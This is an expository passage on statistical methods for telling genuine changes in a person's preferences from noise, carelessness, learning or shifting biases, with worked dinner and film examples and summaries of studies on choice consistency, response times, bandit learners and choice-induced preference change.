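Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, applied the log-odds test to real people. They asked 172 residents of a region in central Germany to choose between programmes for building wind turbines. The programmes differed in the size of the wind farms, the height of the turbines, their distance from homes, the harm to a bird of prey called the red kite, and a surcharge on electricity bills. Each person chose from five sets of three programmes, and again from the same sets eleven months later.

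People made the same choice 59% of the time, a rate that fixed preferences can produce. Someone with fixed preferences who picks their favourite programme 74% of the time, and each of the others 13% of the time, would also repeat their earlier choice 59% of the time. With fixed preferences and a fixed β, moves from one programme to another should be about as common as moves back. Overall, they were. For example, 69 choices moved from programme A to programme B and 51 from B to A, a difference that chance could easily produce.

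The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to each feature. A change in β would multiply all the weights by the same factor, so they tested whether one set of weights, multiplied by some factor at the second date, could explain both sets of answers. It could not. The chi-square statistic was 75.40, and a fit that poor would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Allowing β to change had lowered the statistic by only 0.36, from 75.76, whereas significance usually requires a drop of 3.84. Liebe and colleagues nevertheless estimate that β was 8% higher the second time and call this a significant, though weak, learning effect.

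So noise alone does not explain the change, but the changes in individual weights seem modest. The weight on a smaller loss of red kites fell from 0.60 to 0.50, which is within sampling error. The researchers also calculated how much people would pay for each feature by dividing its weight by the weight on price. β multiplies both weights and cancels out, so it cannot cause a change in this amount. The amount changed significantly for only one feature. The overall test also covers other parts of the model, including people's general tendency to choose the programme without a surcharge, and these may account for some of the rejection.

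Studies of this kind can also make people look more consistent than they are. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a study of attitudes to food technology, found that the people who agreed to a second survey had been more consistent in the first one. Liebe and colleagues interviewed about half of their original 355 respondents again, and if the same pattern held in their study, the half they didn't interview again was less consistent on average.

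### The order of choices

The log-odds test needs a date at which to divide the record, and the observer may not have one. The order of the choices can help to find it. Suppose a user orders dinner twenty times, choosing Thai in nine of the first ten orders and Italian in nine of the last ten. If the user has no preference and chooses each cuisine half the time, the probability of this exact record is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the user picks their favourite 90% of the time, and the favourite switched from Thai to Italian after the tenth order, the probability is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 1.5 in a thousand, which is about 1,570 times higher.

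This comparison overstates the evidence for a switch over no preference, because the observer picked the date of the switch after seeing the record. A switch could have come after any of the first nineteen orders. If each date was equally likely beforehand, the switch after the tenth order contributes 1,570/19, or about 83, to the overall ratio. The other dates bring the total to roughly 100. An observer who initially gave such a switch a 1% chance should now think it about as likely as not.

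If the same twenty orders alternated between Thai and Italian, their probability for the user with no preference would still be 0.5²⁰. But a single switch would explain them very badly, and the evidence would favour a fixed chooser by more than 5,000 to one. Ten Thai and ten Italian orders can come in 184,756 sequences, and only 101 have at least nine Thai orders in the first ten. The original record would therefore be surprising for any user whose choices are independent and have fixed probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.

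Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, applies a similar idea to experiments in which a person answers the same set of questions several times. The method counts how many answers differ between each pair of repetitions. If the person draws each answer independently from fixed probabilities, the counts should be about the same for every pair. If the person's preferences changed after the third of six repetitions, the counts will be low for pairs within the first three or within the last three and high for pairs that span the change, so they will vary more than expected from independent answers.

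Other methods deal with many options at once. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) gives each option a score, as the Boltzmann model does, and estimates when the scores suddenly change. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) also uses known features of the options. It applies minimum description length, adding a change only if doing so shortens the total description of the data. This criterion resembles Liang's penalty for each extra preference, but takes account of dates.

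Like Shehab and colleagues' algorithm, these methods can mistake growing carelessness for a change in preferences. To guard against this, the observer can use the order of the choices to find when behaviour changed, then compare the log odds before and after. In the example of twenty dinners, a fall in β cannot explain the change because the favourite reversed, but it could have explained Thai falling only from 90% of orders to 60%.

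### Repeated ratings

Numerical ratings allow a different test. Suppose a user rates Thai food every Friday, and each rating y_t is the food's current value to the user plus an error. To keep the notation simple, let θ_t be this one value. If it follows a random walk, meaning that it moves by a random amount each week, then

y_t = θ_t + e_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + w_t

The errors e_t have variance r, the weekly movements w_t have variance q, and all of them are independent with mean zero. The observer sees only the ratings and wants to know q, the amount of drift, and r, the amount of noise.

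The change in the rating from one week to the next is

Δy_t = w_t + e_t − e_{t−1}

It contains one movement and two errors, so its variance is

Var(Δy_t) = q + 2r

The change in the previous week is w_{t−1} + e_{t−1} − e_{t−2}. The two changes share only the error e_{t−1}, which appears with a minus sign in one and a plus sign in the other, so

Cov(Δy_t, Δy_{t−1}) = −r

If a user rates a meal too highly one week, the rating tends to rise that week and fall back the next, whereas a real change in taste doesn't cause the rating to fall back.

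Suppose the weekly changes have a variance of 2.5 and the covariance between successive changes is −1. Then the noise variance r is 1, and the drift variance q is 2.5 − 2r, or 0.5. The correlation between successive changes is −1 divided by 2.5, or −0.4. It would be −0.5 if the ratings contained only noise and zero if they contained only drift, so it measures the relative amounts of noise and drift regardless of the size of the rating scale.

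Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use the same model to study how people and animals learn about changing rewards. They call q volatility and r stochasticity. Both make observations more variable, but in their simulations volatility made successive observations more alike and stochasticity made them less alike. The balance also determines how far a learner should move its estimate towards each new observation. The best fraction is

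α = (w + q) / (w + q + r)

where w is now the learner's remaining uncertainty, expressed as a variance. With q at 0.5 and r at 1, α settles at one half, so an assistant should move its estimate halfway to each new rating. If it mistook all the variation for drift, it would adopt the latest rating outright, and if it mistook it all for noise, it would average the whole record. Both mistakes make its predictions worse.

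Piray and Daw show that a learner unable to detect noise will attribute it to change, and one unable to detect change will attribute it to noise. They suggest that people with anxiety disorders mistake noise for change. Most people seem able to tell the two apart to some extent. In two large experiments in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (2024), participants who saw only a series of observations learned faster when volatility (change) was higher and more slowly when stochasticity (noise) was higher.

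Yes-or-no data are less useful for this test because their average determines their variance, as Piray and Daw point out about experiments with rewards that are either given or withheld. If a user chooses Thai 70% of the time, the variance of those choices must be 0.7 × 0.3, so the observer cannot estimate the noise separately.

### How much data the tests need

An estimate of log odds from n independent choices has a standard error of about 1/√(n · p · (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. Telling log odds of 1 from log odds of 0.5 takes about 150 choices in each period if the difference must be at least twice its standard error. With 150 choices, the test would detect a real change of 0.5 only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 290 choices in each period.

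The same approximation shows how much data the other tests need. The log-odds test needs little when a preference reverses but a lot when only the ratio changes.

| What the observer wants to detect | Data needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| Log odds of one pair falling from 1 to 0.5, whatever the cause | 150 choices in each period |
| Log odds of two pairs going from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), which β cannot explain | 18 choices per pair in each period, 72 in total |
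| Log odds of two pairs going from (2, 1) to (1, 1), which β cannot explain | 160 choices per pair in each period, 640 in total |
| A drift variance of 0.5 in ratings with a noise variance of 1 | 216 ratings |

At one rating a week, collecting the amount of data in the last row would take more than four years. After one year, the estimate of q would be 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.5, so the observer could not rule out zero drift. More efficient estimators than the two moments would need somewhat less data. An assistant that sees hundreds of choices a day, such as which songs a user skips, could collect enough within a week, but one that orders dinner on Fridays could at best detect large changes.

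### Response times

Choices cannot separate a general loss of interest from growing carelessness, but the time people take to choose sometimes can. In the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions between two options, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The evidence starts at zero and moves at an average rate v, the difference in value between the options. The person picks the first option if it reaches b and the second if it reaches −b. A high threshold means a cautious person who waits for more evidence. (The "drift" in the model's name is the movement of evidence during a single decision, not preference drift.)

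The log odds of choosing the first option are 2bv, so if we look only at choices, this is the Boltzmann model with β equal to 2b. The average response time depends on b and v differently. The evidence ends at b or −b, and its average end point is b · tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Since it moves at an average rate v, the average time must be

(b / v) · tanh(bv)

The share of choices gives the product bv, and the average time then gives b. The table shows two users who start out the same. Thai food falls from 73% to 62% of each user's orders, but for different reasons.

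| | Threshold b | Value difference v | Share choosing Thai | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Preference halves | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Caution halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |

The user who has lost interest takes slightly longer to decide, while the careless one decides in about a quarter of the time.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for people who compare pairs of AI answers to help train a language model. These people are anonymous, have different preferences, and may each make only one comparison, but they share the same unknown threshold. Their average preference can be identified from their choices and response times together, but not from their choices alone.

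Their method first estimates b from the fastest responses, since evidence rarely reaches a high threshold quickly, whatever the person prefers. It then gives each response time a weight that depends on b. The weights count as positive when the person chose the first option and negative when they chose the second, and their average gives the average preference. An earlier paper, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), had shown that such estimates become accurate quickly as data accumulate. The method allows the preference to differ from one choice to the next, so an observer could also apply it to one user whose tastes vary from week to week, and compare the averages before and after June. The threshold would have to stay constant within each period.

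The theorem depends heavily on this condition. If the threshold varies, Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate of b approaches the lowest value in the data, so a few careless evenings could distort the result for a whole year. A fixed delay before the person starts deciding, such as time spent reading the menu, makes the basic estimate of b grow without limit. The researchers' correction for this assumes that the delay is constant, but a user may read the menu faster as the app becomes familiar.

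The evidence from real people is also limited. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They used each person's choices to calculate a target for the group's average preference, then tried to recover it from anonymous samples. Cosine similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone. But cosine similarity measures only the relative importance of money and delay, not the overall strength of preference, so this comparison doesn't test whether response times can separate a loss of interest from carelessness.

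A more basic difficulty is that response times can separate caution from the rate of evidence, but can't separate value from attention without another assumption. Echenique and colleagues set the rate of evidence equal to the difference in value, whereas *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on using response times to train AI models, describes the common practice of multiplying the difference by a coefficient. That coefficient could change too. A distracted user may take in evidence half as efficiently, which would slow the rate just as a loss of interest would.

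#### Response times without a model of noise

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) showed that response times can reveal which option a person prefers even if the observer does not know how the noise is distributed. The paper assumes that the value a person places on each option fluctuates, and that the average of these values is the person's real preference. Choices alone reveal nothing about that average, because the person may usually value one option slightly more and occasionally value the other much more.

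They illustrate this with a choice between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, and they choose the certain payment 60% of the time. But when they prefer the gamble, they tend to prefer it by more, so the gamble has the higher average value for them. An observer who assumed symmetric noise, as in the Boltzmann model, would wrongly conclude that the certain payment had the higher value.

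Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption that people decide faster when the options differ more in value at that moment. A person must then prefer x to y on average if, within every time limit, they choose x at least as often as y. In the gamble example, the fastest choices mostly favour the gamble, but choices overall favour the certain payment. Neither option leads at every time limit, so the observer draws no conclusion rather than the wrong one.

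This gives a demanding test for preference drift. If Thai leads at every time limit before June and Italian leads at every time limit afterwards, the user's average preference has reversed, even if the shape of the noise also changed in June. The test doesn't use β, and it also works for data from the Boltzmann and drift-diffusion models. But it cannot detect a preference that only weakens, and it is valid only if the noise averages zero, which rules out systematic bias.

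### Anchor ratings

Another way to separate strength of preference from noise is to ask about each option on its own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that an option's value is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all comparisons unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two *anchor ratings*, which record whether the option's value is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂.

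Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the two thresholds. The observer can work them out from how often the option passes each one. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose a Thai meal counts as "acceptable" above 0 and "good" above 2, and a user calls it acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time. Its mean m is then at the high threshold and one standard deviation s above the low one, so m and s are both 2. If Italian food has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, the user would prefer Thai in 76% of direct comparisons.

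This share drops to 64% if the user loses interest and the mean for Thai falls to 1, or if the means stay the same but both standard deviations double. In both cases the user now calls Thai acceptable 69% of the time. But the user who has lost interest calls it good only 31% of the time, while the noisier user still does so 50% of the time.

The thresholds must mean the same thing at both dates. If users judge "good" by comparison with what they have enjoyed lately, a loss of interest may lower the threshold along with the values, and the anchors will not reveal the loss. The noise must also be the same in ratings and comparisons, which is doubtful for someone who taps quickly through a menu but thinks carefully about a question. Fang and colleagues did not test either condition on a person over time. They obtained their anchor labels from other AI models and placed the thresholds at fixed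 positions in the distribution of scores. Recalculating such thresholds every month would remove any general loss of interest from the data.

### Changing biases and correlated errors

All these tests can fail if a bias changes. Suppose a bias adds c_t to the apparent advantage of option a. The log odds become

β_t · (v_t(a) − v_t(b) + c_t)

Only the sum of the value difference and the bias affects choices, so a bias that moves over time can produce the same choices as any change in preference. If the Italian restaurant cuts its delivery time from fifty minutes to ten in June, a user who gives in to fast delivery will start ordering Italian. The odds will change only for pairs that include the Italian restaurant, so the log-odds test will rule out a change in β, and the order of the choices will correctly date the change to June. Both results will look like preference drift. Response times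 may make this worse, because people often give in to temptation quickly, and a quick choice looks like a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the interpretation of response times.

Ratings help only if the bias does not also affect them. A user might rate Thai higher every week while ordering Italian, and the observer would still have to decide whether the ratings or the orders reflect the user's preference. Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for comparisons in which they suspect a bias, so that these count for less. This is useful when the observer knows which comparisons the bias affects, but a choice with a low β still counts as evidence that the user prefers the chosen option, even if the bias produced the choice.

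Errors that persist over time violate the order-based test's assumption that, apart from changes in preference, each choice is independent of the last. Suppose that in the record of twenty dinners the one early Italian order came first and the one late Thai order came last, so the user ordered Italian once, Thai nine times, Italian nine times, and Thai once. Someone with no preference who repeats their last order 80% of the time, because the app puts it at the top of the screen, is about 118 times more likely to produce this record than someone who chooses at random each time. For a single switch in preference, averaged over the possible dates, the figure was about 100. The record therefore does not favour a change in preference over simple repetition, which is common in shopping data. Repetition also makes large samples less informative. With this much repetition, it would take about 600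 orders to estimate the user's Thai share as precisely as 150 independent orders would.

Persistent moods have a similar effect on ratings. Suppose a user's taste never changes, but mood adds an error to each weekly rating, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive weeks. The weekly changes in rating have a variance of 1, and consecutive changes have a covariance of −0.25. The two formulas give a noise variance of 0.25 and a drift variance of 0.5, although the true drift is zero.

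Comparing ratings further apart can reveal whether a passing mood has been mistaken for a drift in taste. If the drift were real, the difference between ratings ten weeks apart would have a variance of 5.5. With a mood, the variance is only about 2, because the mood passes. This test works only if the record is much longer than the mood. If a low mood lasts as long as the record, its effect on the ratings looks the same as a lasting change in taste.

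## People who are still learning what they like

People with fixed tastes can still change their behaviour permanently as they learn what those tastes are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. Their streaming history shows a mix of genres and then a long run of thrillers, as it would if they had lost interest in the other genres.

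Researchers study this kind of learning with *bandits*, named after slot machines, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80% of thrillers and 50% of comedies, but knows neither figure. They have watched three comedies, enjoyed two, and never seen a thriller. They estimate their chance of enjoying a genre as (films enjoyed + 1) / (films watched + 2), which gives 60% for comedies and 50% for thrillers, and they always pick the genre with the higher estimate. If the next two comedies disappoint them, their estimate for comedies drops to 43%, so they try a thriller. If they like it, their estimate for thrillers rises to 67%, and there is only a 4% chance that the next two thrillers both disappoint them and send them back to comedies.

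An observer using the log-odds test would mistake this switch for preference drift, although θ has not changed. If a Boltzmann chooser is still learning, the log odds of choosing a over b are

β_t · (v̂_t(a) − v̂_t(b))

where v̂_t(a) is the person's current estimate of the value of a. A change in the estimates has exactly the same effect on choices as an equal change in the values themselves.

Whether the viewer was still learning what they like or their tastes changed, we would say in everyday speech that their preference has changed, and the service should suggest a thriller tonight. The difference matters for other decisions. If the viewer was learning, the early comedies are weak evidence of what they enjoy, and they might like a genre they have never tried even more than thrillers. If their tastes changed, the comedies are good evidence of what they used to like, and perhaps of what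 they might like again.

### What an observer can recover from a learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how well a predictor can infer a learner's reward function R* from the learner's actions. The learner sees the reward for each action, but the predictor does not. Any such inference needs an assumption about the planner, so they consider two kinds of learner.

The first is a *no-regret learner*. Over T steps, the learner's total regret satisfies

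Σ_t [R*(a*) − R*(a_t)] ≤ f(T)

where a* is the best action, a_t is the action at step t, and f(T) grows more slowly than T. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. If f(T) is √T, the learner loses at most 0.1 per step over 100 steps and at most 0.01 per step over 10,000.

The second is a Boltzmann learner, who follows the Boltzmann rule but uses R̂_t, their current estimate of the reward function, in place of the true one. The estimates must converge to the truth quickly enough that

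Σ_t max_a |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T)

with f(T) growing no faster than some power of T below 1.

The paper measures the predictor's mistakes in three ways. The *best-response distance* is the reward lost by taking the action the predictor estimates to be best. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the Boltzmann choice probabilities implied by the predictor's estimate with those implied by R*. The strictest measure is the largest error in the value of any action. The paper adds up each error over all T steps, and a guarantee is useful if it shows that the total grows more slowly than T.

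| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Guarantee proved: at most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured |
| KL divergence | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any value | Proved impossible | Guarantee proved |

The table applies both to simple repeated choices and to problems with *states*, where actions affect the situations a person meets later. For problems with states, the first bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

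A predictor can find a no-regret learner's best action by guessing at each step that it is the learner's previous action. The predictor then has the same losses as the learner, one step later, plus at most 1 for the first guess when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The impossibility proof uses a learner who takes the same action every time. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers. The four genres might all be worth 0.25 to them, or thrillers might be worth 1 and the rest nothing. The viewer behaves the same way and has no regret in either case. The two reward functions differ by 0.75 in the value of thrillers, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.375 for one of them every evening, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of evenings, T. If the thrillers run out, the service can't use the viewing history to determine whether a comedy would be as good or worth nothing to the viewer.

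A Boltzmann learner keeps choosing every genre occasionally, and how often they choose the ones they like less reveals how much they value them. The predictor calculates each genre's share of the choices, then finds the values that would produce those shares. Choices from the learning period distort the shares, but they make up a shrinking part of the record. If f(T) is √T, the total error grows roughly as √(T log T), and most of it comes from the predictor's limited sample rather than from the learner's early misjudgements.

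Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the two remaining Boltzmann cases as open. They conjecture that the total KL error grows no faster than √T, and prove that a good guarantee for KL would also imply one for the best-response distance. Weaker guarantees follow from the bound they proved. If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the real best, and the KL divergence is at most 2βε. But the bound becomes very loose when the person rarely chooses some action, and it applies only after the person has tried every action once.

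All these results assume that R* is fixed, so they show what an observer can infer from someone known to be learning, but not how to tell whether someone is learning. The copying rule still works if tastes change, because each change of favourite adds at most 1 to the loss from the viewer's own mistakes. Counting shares fails in that case, because a viewer who loved comedies until June and thrillers afterwards would seem to like both equally. So an assistant can often suggest the right film without knowing whether the viewer is learning or their tastes are changing, but it needs to know this before it estimates anything more than the favourite.

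### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues showed in 2019 that an assistant can do harm by assuming that someone who is still learning their own tastes already knows them. In their *assistive multi-armed bandit*, the person suggests an arm each round, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and only the person sees the reward. The simulations had four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise gave nothing.

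The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward. In the last column, the assistant assumed that the person knew the best arm but sometimes chose another by mistake.

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes known tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record, but picks at random one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm after a reward, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
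| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the assistant made the wrong assumption, four of the five learners did worse with its help than without it. For three of the learners, an observer who made the same assumption and watched five choices estimated the arms' payoffs less accurately than one who ignored the choices.

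The person who repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a failure gained the most from assistance. This strategy works poorly alone because the person keeps leaving good arms after bad luck. But the assistant can infer exactly what the last reward was from the person's next suggestion, and can then do the learning for both of them. The pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

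Chan and colleagues also prove that an assistant that always picks the person's most frequent choice can get stuck on a worse option. Suppose a viewer knows how much they like comedies, tries one thriller, and happens to get a bad one. They go back to comedies and the assistant plays only comedies from then on, so neither learns that the viewer would enjoy thrillers more. Copying was safe for Abdel Sadek and colleagues because their predictor only observes, while this assistant controls what the person experiences.

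Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that learners can reveal more about their preferences than people who already know what to do. In their simplest example, someone chooses between two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A learner who gets an apple and then tends to repeat the action probably likes apples. To infer this, an observer has to see the fruit as well as the action.

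They also simulated agents in a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. After watching a learning agent make 181 attempts, an observer who assumed it wasn't learning gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. The opposite mistake, assuming that an experienced agent was still learning, was about as bad. An observer who allowed for learning but had the details wrong usually did much better. For one type of learner, observers who assumed any of a wide range of wrong learning rules still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

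None of these studies used real people, whose learning rules are unknown. A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024), presents a method that recovers an agent's rewards while it is still learning. The method requires the agent to update its behaviour by a known formula at a known rate, which is reasonable for some software but unrealistic for a film viewer.

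### Signs that someone is learning

If tastes are fixed, a person's estimates of what they like should change less as they gain experience. Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of thrillers varies from film to film with a variance of 1, and they estimate the genre's value by averaging. After n films, the next one moves the average by only 1/(n + 1) of the difference between that film and the average. After 25 thrillers, all the thrillers they watch later would typically shift their estimate by only about 0.2. Preference drift need not slow down. If the genre's value to the viewer follows a random walk with a variance of just 0.01 a week, it would typically move by about 0.7 in a year.

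Whether someone is still learning what they like depends on their experience with each option, not on how much time has passed. A viewer who has used the service for ten years may know nothing about westerns and could still discover that they love them. Changes between familiar options are therefore the most informative. If someone has watched a hundred comedies and a hundred thrillers and then reverses their preference, learning is a poor explanation. It is less safe to infer learning because behaviour has stopped changing, since a sudden change in taste that then settles leaves a similar record.

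Exploration should also depend on how useful new information is. Someone leaving town tomorrow has little reason to try an unknown restaurant, while someone staying for a year could return many times if it is good. Psychologists test this with the *horizon task*, which Wang and Wilson (2026) ran with 65 people in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*. In each game, participants chose between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictated the first four choices, which showed participants either two payouts from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. Participants then had either one free choice or six. The researchers compared only the first free choice, because at that point the one-choice and six-choice games differed only in how many choices were left.

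With six choices ahead, people were more likely to pick the machine they had seen only once, which is directed exploration. When they had seen both machines twice, they were also more likely to pick the one with the lower average so far, which is random exploration. Both effects were highly significant. A user who has come to like Italian food has no reason to order it more often just because they have more dinners left in town, so behaviour that changes with the number of choices left is a sign of exploration.

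Random exploration also makes β harder to interpret. In Wang and Wilson's fitted model, people's choices became noisier as the horizon grew, which amounts to a fall in β. A user whose choices become less consistent after signing a year's lease may be exploring, though they would look careless on the log-odds test.

Wang and Wilson tested how random this noise is by secretly giving people the same game twice, several minutes apart. If someone picks the lower-average machine 20% of the time purely at random, their choices in the two games should differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If their choices depend entirely on what they have seen, the two choices should always match. The actual rate fell in between, and the researchers estimated that at least 14% of the variability was a repeatable response to the payouts people had seen. An observer with a better model could therefore predict some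 of what looks like random exploration.

These signs are harder to look for outside the laboratory. Wang and Wilson knew what each participant had seen, but an assistant doesn't know what its user has eaten at friends' houses. The participants in their study were also learning about machines, not their own tastes. A learner may also stay with familiar dishes for a while, since *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* suggests that people with limited memory and time may avoid uncertain options to save effort.

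### Learning a fixed utility

Economists have a more general way to compare the two explanations. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study people whose utility u_t may change over time in any way, and who correctly anticipate how it might change. Someone learning about fixed tastes is a special case, with

u_t = E[ũ | F_t]

Here ũ is the person's true utility, which never changes, and F_t is everything they know at time t. Their utility at time t is their best estimate of ũ, which can rise or fall as information arrives. But they cannot expect it to move in a particular direction, because if they expected tomorrow's estimate to be lower, they would lower today's.

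Frick and colleagues prove that, for simple repeated choices over two periods, one extra condition, which they call *consumption inertia*, characterises this special case. If someone chose Thai from a menu that included Italian, and later chooses between just those two, there must be some chance that they choose Thai again. If a user currently thinks Thai is better by 1, their possible later estimates of the difference must average 1, so they cannot all be negative.

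Nearly all the later estimates can be negative, however. The later estimate might be −1 with probability 80% and 9 with probability 20%, which averages 1, and four users in five would then switch to Italian. The condition also applies only when the later choice is between two options. Suppose a viewer doesn't know whether they love horror and hate comedies or the reverse, and chooses thrillers as a safe middle option. Once they find out, they will always pick horror or comedy over thrillers when all three are available, although their tastes never changed.

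The condition is so weak that people whose tastes really change can satisfy it. Suppose each month a user has a 50% chance of keeping their current taste and otherwise gets a new one at random. Half the users who chose Thai will still prefer it, so the condition holds, and the theorem implies that learning about fixed tastes could have produced the same choices.

A different condition in the same paper can distinguish this user from a learner. Someone learning about fixed tastes would never commit to Thai this month and Italian next month if they could commit to either one for both months, because they expect whichever they think is better now to be better later too. Suppose this user prefers Thai by 1 today, but has a 0.5 chance of getting new tastes next month, which favour Italian by 2 on average. The expected advantage of Thai next month is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so they would choose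 Thai followed by Italian. An assistant could test for this by offering such plans as subscriptions. But the test detects only changes that people expect. If a taste is as likely to strengthen as to weaken, its expected value next month is its value today, and the person will choose the same plans as a learner.

Two further obstacles make these results hard to apply to the film viewer. First, in the main model, information arrives whatever the person chooses, whereas the viewer learns about thrillers only by watching them. Frick and colleagues say that an extension could allow for this. Second, their conditions concern probabilities of choice, which an economist estimates from many people. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, point out that if preferences may change freely, any one person's series of choices is consistent with the model, so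 testing it requires records of many people over time. In an experiment where people repeatedly chose among lotteries, they found that fixed preferences could not explain the group's choices, but changing ones could.

### Exploring because tastes change

The signs of learning are clearest when tastes are fixed, but people whose tastes drift also have reason to explore. *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* notes that gathering information makes more sense for someone who believes outcomes can change. Psychologists study this with *restless bandits*, which are tasks whose payoffs change over time. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* says they motivate people to keep exploring.

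In Piray and Daw's model, drift in a person's tastes keeps the weight on each new experience from shrinking to zero, so the hundredth thriller can affect a viewer's estimate of how much they like thrillers about as much as the tenth. The viewer also becomes less certain about options they have stopped choosing. If the drift variance is 0.01 a week and their uncertainty about comedies has a variance of 0.05, that variance will grow to 0.57 after a year without comedies. Trying a comedy again is then sensible, even if their tastes turn out to be the same.

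Exploration that continues for years may mean only that a person thinks their tastes could change. A real change can also set off a burst of exploration. A viewer who gets tired of thrillers may sample westerns, documentaries and horror before settling on one of them, and until then their record will look like a new user's. The best evidence in that record of a changed preference is that they left a genre they already knew well, but they could also have left because of a run of bad thrillers.

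## Experiments in which people rate, choose and rate again

A person's tastes may also change because of the choices they make. Someone who picks the Italian restaurant may like it more afterwards simply because they picked it. Psychologists thought for half a century that they could measure this effect with the *free-choice paradigm*, a design that J. W. Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters or records, then choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate the whole set again. The measure of change is the *spread*:

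spread = (change in the chosen item's rating) − (change in the rejected item's rating)

In many studies, people's ratings of the chosen item rose and their ratings of the rejected item fell. Most psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people relieve by thinking less of what they rejected. According to a rival theory, self-perception, people work out what they like from what they have done, much as they would work out a stranger's tastes from the stranger's actions. The effect seemed very general. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) lists reports of it in amnesic patients, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys.

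But the design can produce a positive spread even if nobody's preferences change, as Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010).

### How noise alone produces a spread

Suppose each rating is a true value plus an error, as in the earlier model of weekly ratings. A user's true values are 6.5 for Thai food and 7.5 for Italian, but because of errors they rate both at 7. They then choose Italian, which they prefer. When they rate the two again, the ratings average 6.5 for Thai and 7.5 for Italian. Italian has gained half a point and Thai has lost as much, so the spread is 1 even though the user's preferences have not changed.

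If the user instead picks Thai by mistake, the spread averages −1. The average spread is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if they pick the better option 80% of the time, and zero only if they choose at random.

If someone rates two cuisines equally, the ratings alone give no reason to expect either rating to rise the second time. The person's choice between them is another measurement of the same preference, and it indicates which rating was probably too low. Chen and Risen's argument assumes only that ratings are right on average but contain some error, and that people are more likely to choose what they prefer. Almost every model of choice includes these assumptions.

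Brehm and many later researchers used control groups, who rated the items twice without choosing between them. Because the researchers couldn't know which item these people would have chosen, they measured how much the higher-rated item's lead over the lower-rated one grew. They then left out anyone in the experimental group who had chosen the lower-rated item, about a quarter of participants on average. These people's first ratings were the most likely to be wrong, and so the most likely to reverse the second time. The control group still included people like them, which made the remaining choosers look as if their preferences had changed.

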